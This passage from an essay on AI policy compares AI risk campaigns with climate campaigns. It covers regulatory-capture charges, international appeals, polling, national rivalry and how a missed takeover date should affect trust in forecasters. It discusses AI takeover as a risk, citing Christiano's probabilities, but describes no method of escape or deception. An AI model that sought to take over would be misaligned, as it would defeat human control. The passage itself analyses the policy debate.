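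David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that would burden a new competitor. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of them. Whether the law favoured the leaders would depend on details such as how large a company had to be before it applied. The danger could also be real even if the people warning of it would profit from the rules.

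Two international appeals came the same month. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. His deadline sets governments a task, as a closing date for coal plants does, but there is no penalty for a country that misses it.

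None of these steps is a declaration of emergency. The energy emergency that the United States declared in 2025 concerns AI only indirectly, as a user of electricity. Most governments that declared an AI emergency would face the same problem as the councils that declared climate emergencies, because few governments besides those of the United States and China have much control over the leading AI companies.

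American voters would apparently accept more action on AI than their government has taken. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, though respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that support for oversight held up under several wordings, even when the question included the strongest objection.

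This support does not seem to depend on believing that a threshold is near. In Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Yet the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks until 2037, nine years later than the superforecasters did. Many people evidently want rules now because they worry about jobs, children or privacy.

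Politicians can still ignore a widely held view if people don't feel strongly about it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe 2025 surveys in five countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The issue may also be dividing the parties. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent.

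### Humanity's security and national security

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states seldom treat threats to all of humanity as security emergencies. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that armies, balances of power and self-help no longer provide security when every country's survival depends on the others. He attributed states' repeated failure to act on this mainly to rivalry. A great power that sees a technology as a way to gain or lose power relative to its rivals treats it as a matter of national security, and that concern usually outweighs appeals to protect humanity.

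Scholars call such an appeal macrosecuritisation, an attempt to have a danger treated as a security threat on behalf of a group much larger than one nation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no such attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks nuclear states also resist disarmament because the weapons have become part of how they see themselves, and that these states would have to repair their relations with one another before disarming.

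Trump's answer on China closely fits Sears's explanation. AI is arguably a harder case than climate change, because better AI can directly strengthen a country's armed forces, while carbon dioxide itself gives no military advantage.

National rivalry can also be an argument for caution. Christiano told Patel that the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a partly developed superintelligence, and American companies would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would not bind China, but most of them still supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement would need some way to check that the other side was complying, which has often been a problem in nuclear arms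 control.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy made in humanity's name would protect humanity or globalise power. The question applies to any plan that lets a government decide which AI training may proceed. Public reporting and court review would reduce the danger that such a plan globalises power, as the Inter-American Court's insistence on participation did for climate policy, but people who expect an AI takeover within three years may not want to take the time.

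### Who warns, who profits, and what a missed date costs

Most climate warnings come from scientists at universities and public agencies, and fossil fuel companies have mostly resisted them. Some of the loudest warnings about AI, however, come from people who build and sell it. The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm it already causes.

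Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the idea that such talk distracts the public, but they don't measure the companies' motives, which probably differ. A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, while an employee who owns shares and asks for slower development could lose money. Academics with no product to sell have given similar warnings. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* defends discussing existential risk against a *Nature* editorial that called it fearmongering. As the paper's title suggests, a large enough danger can deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

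The people warning about AI also have more power than climate scientists to act on their warnings. The head of an AI company can stop a training run, as Altman briefly did, while a climate scientist cannot close a coal plant. Critics reasonably ask why other company heads don't do the same. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone only falls behind, the same free-rider problem that countries face over emissions. An agreement among the handful of leading AI companies should be easier to reach than one among nearly 200 countries, provided that competition law allows it and Chinese companies take part.

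A missed date would probably damage the credibility of AI campaigners more than that of climate campaigners. If 2030 passes without an obvious catastrophe, climate scientists can still point to rising temperatures and dying reefs. Warnings of an AI takeover depend more on the judgement of the people giving them, because the only AI failures so far have been small and people contained them. The dates given for AI are also closer, so listeners will remember who gave them.

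The lower the probability attached to a warning, the less a quiet period should count against it. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 50 per cent chance of a takeover within three years and a sceptic's 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within one year at 10 per cent, so a year without one should lower that person's confidence in his view only from 50 to about 47 per cent. After three years without a takeover, it should still be about 34 per cent. A listener who remembers only "takeover within three years" will treat the same three years as a refutation, much as the students in the road-salting games lost more trust in plain advice than in stated probabilities.

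Christiano's three-year estimate is also conditional. If the companies take precautions and nothing happens, people could credit the precautions or decide that the danger was never real, and there may be no way to tell which is right. Unlike a campaign built on a near date, the tools requested in the July letter would still be useful if the date turned out to be wrong by ten years.
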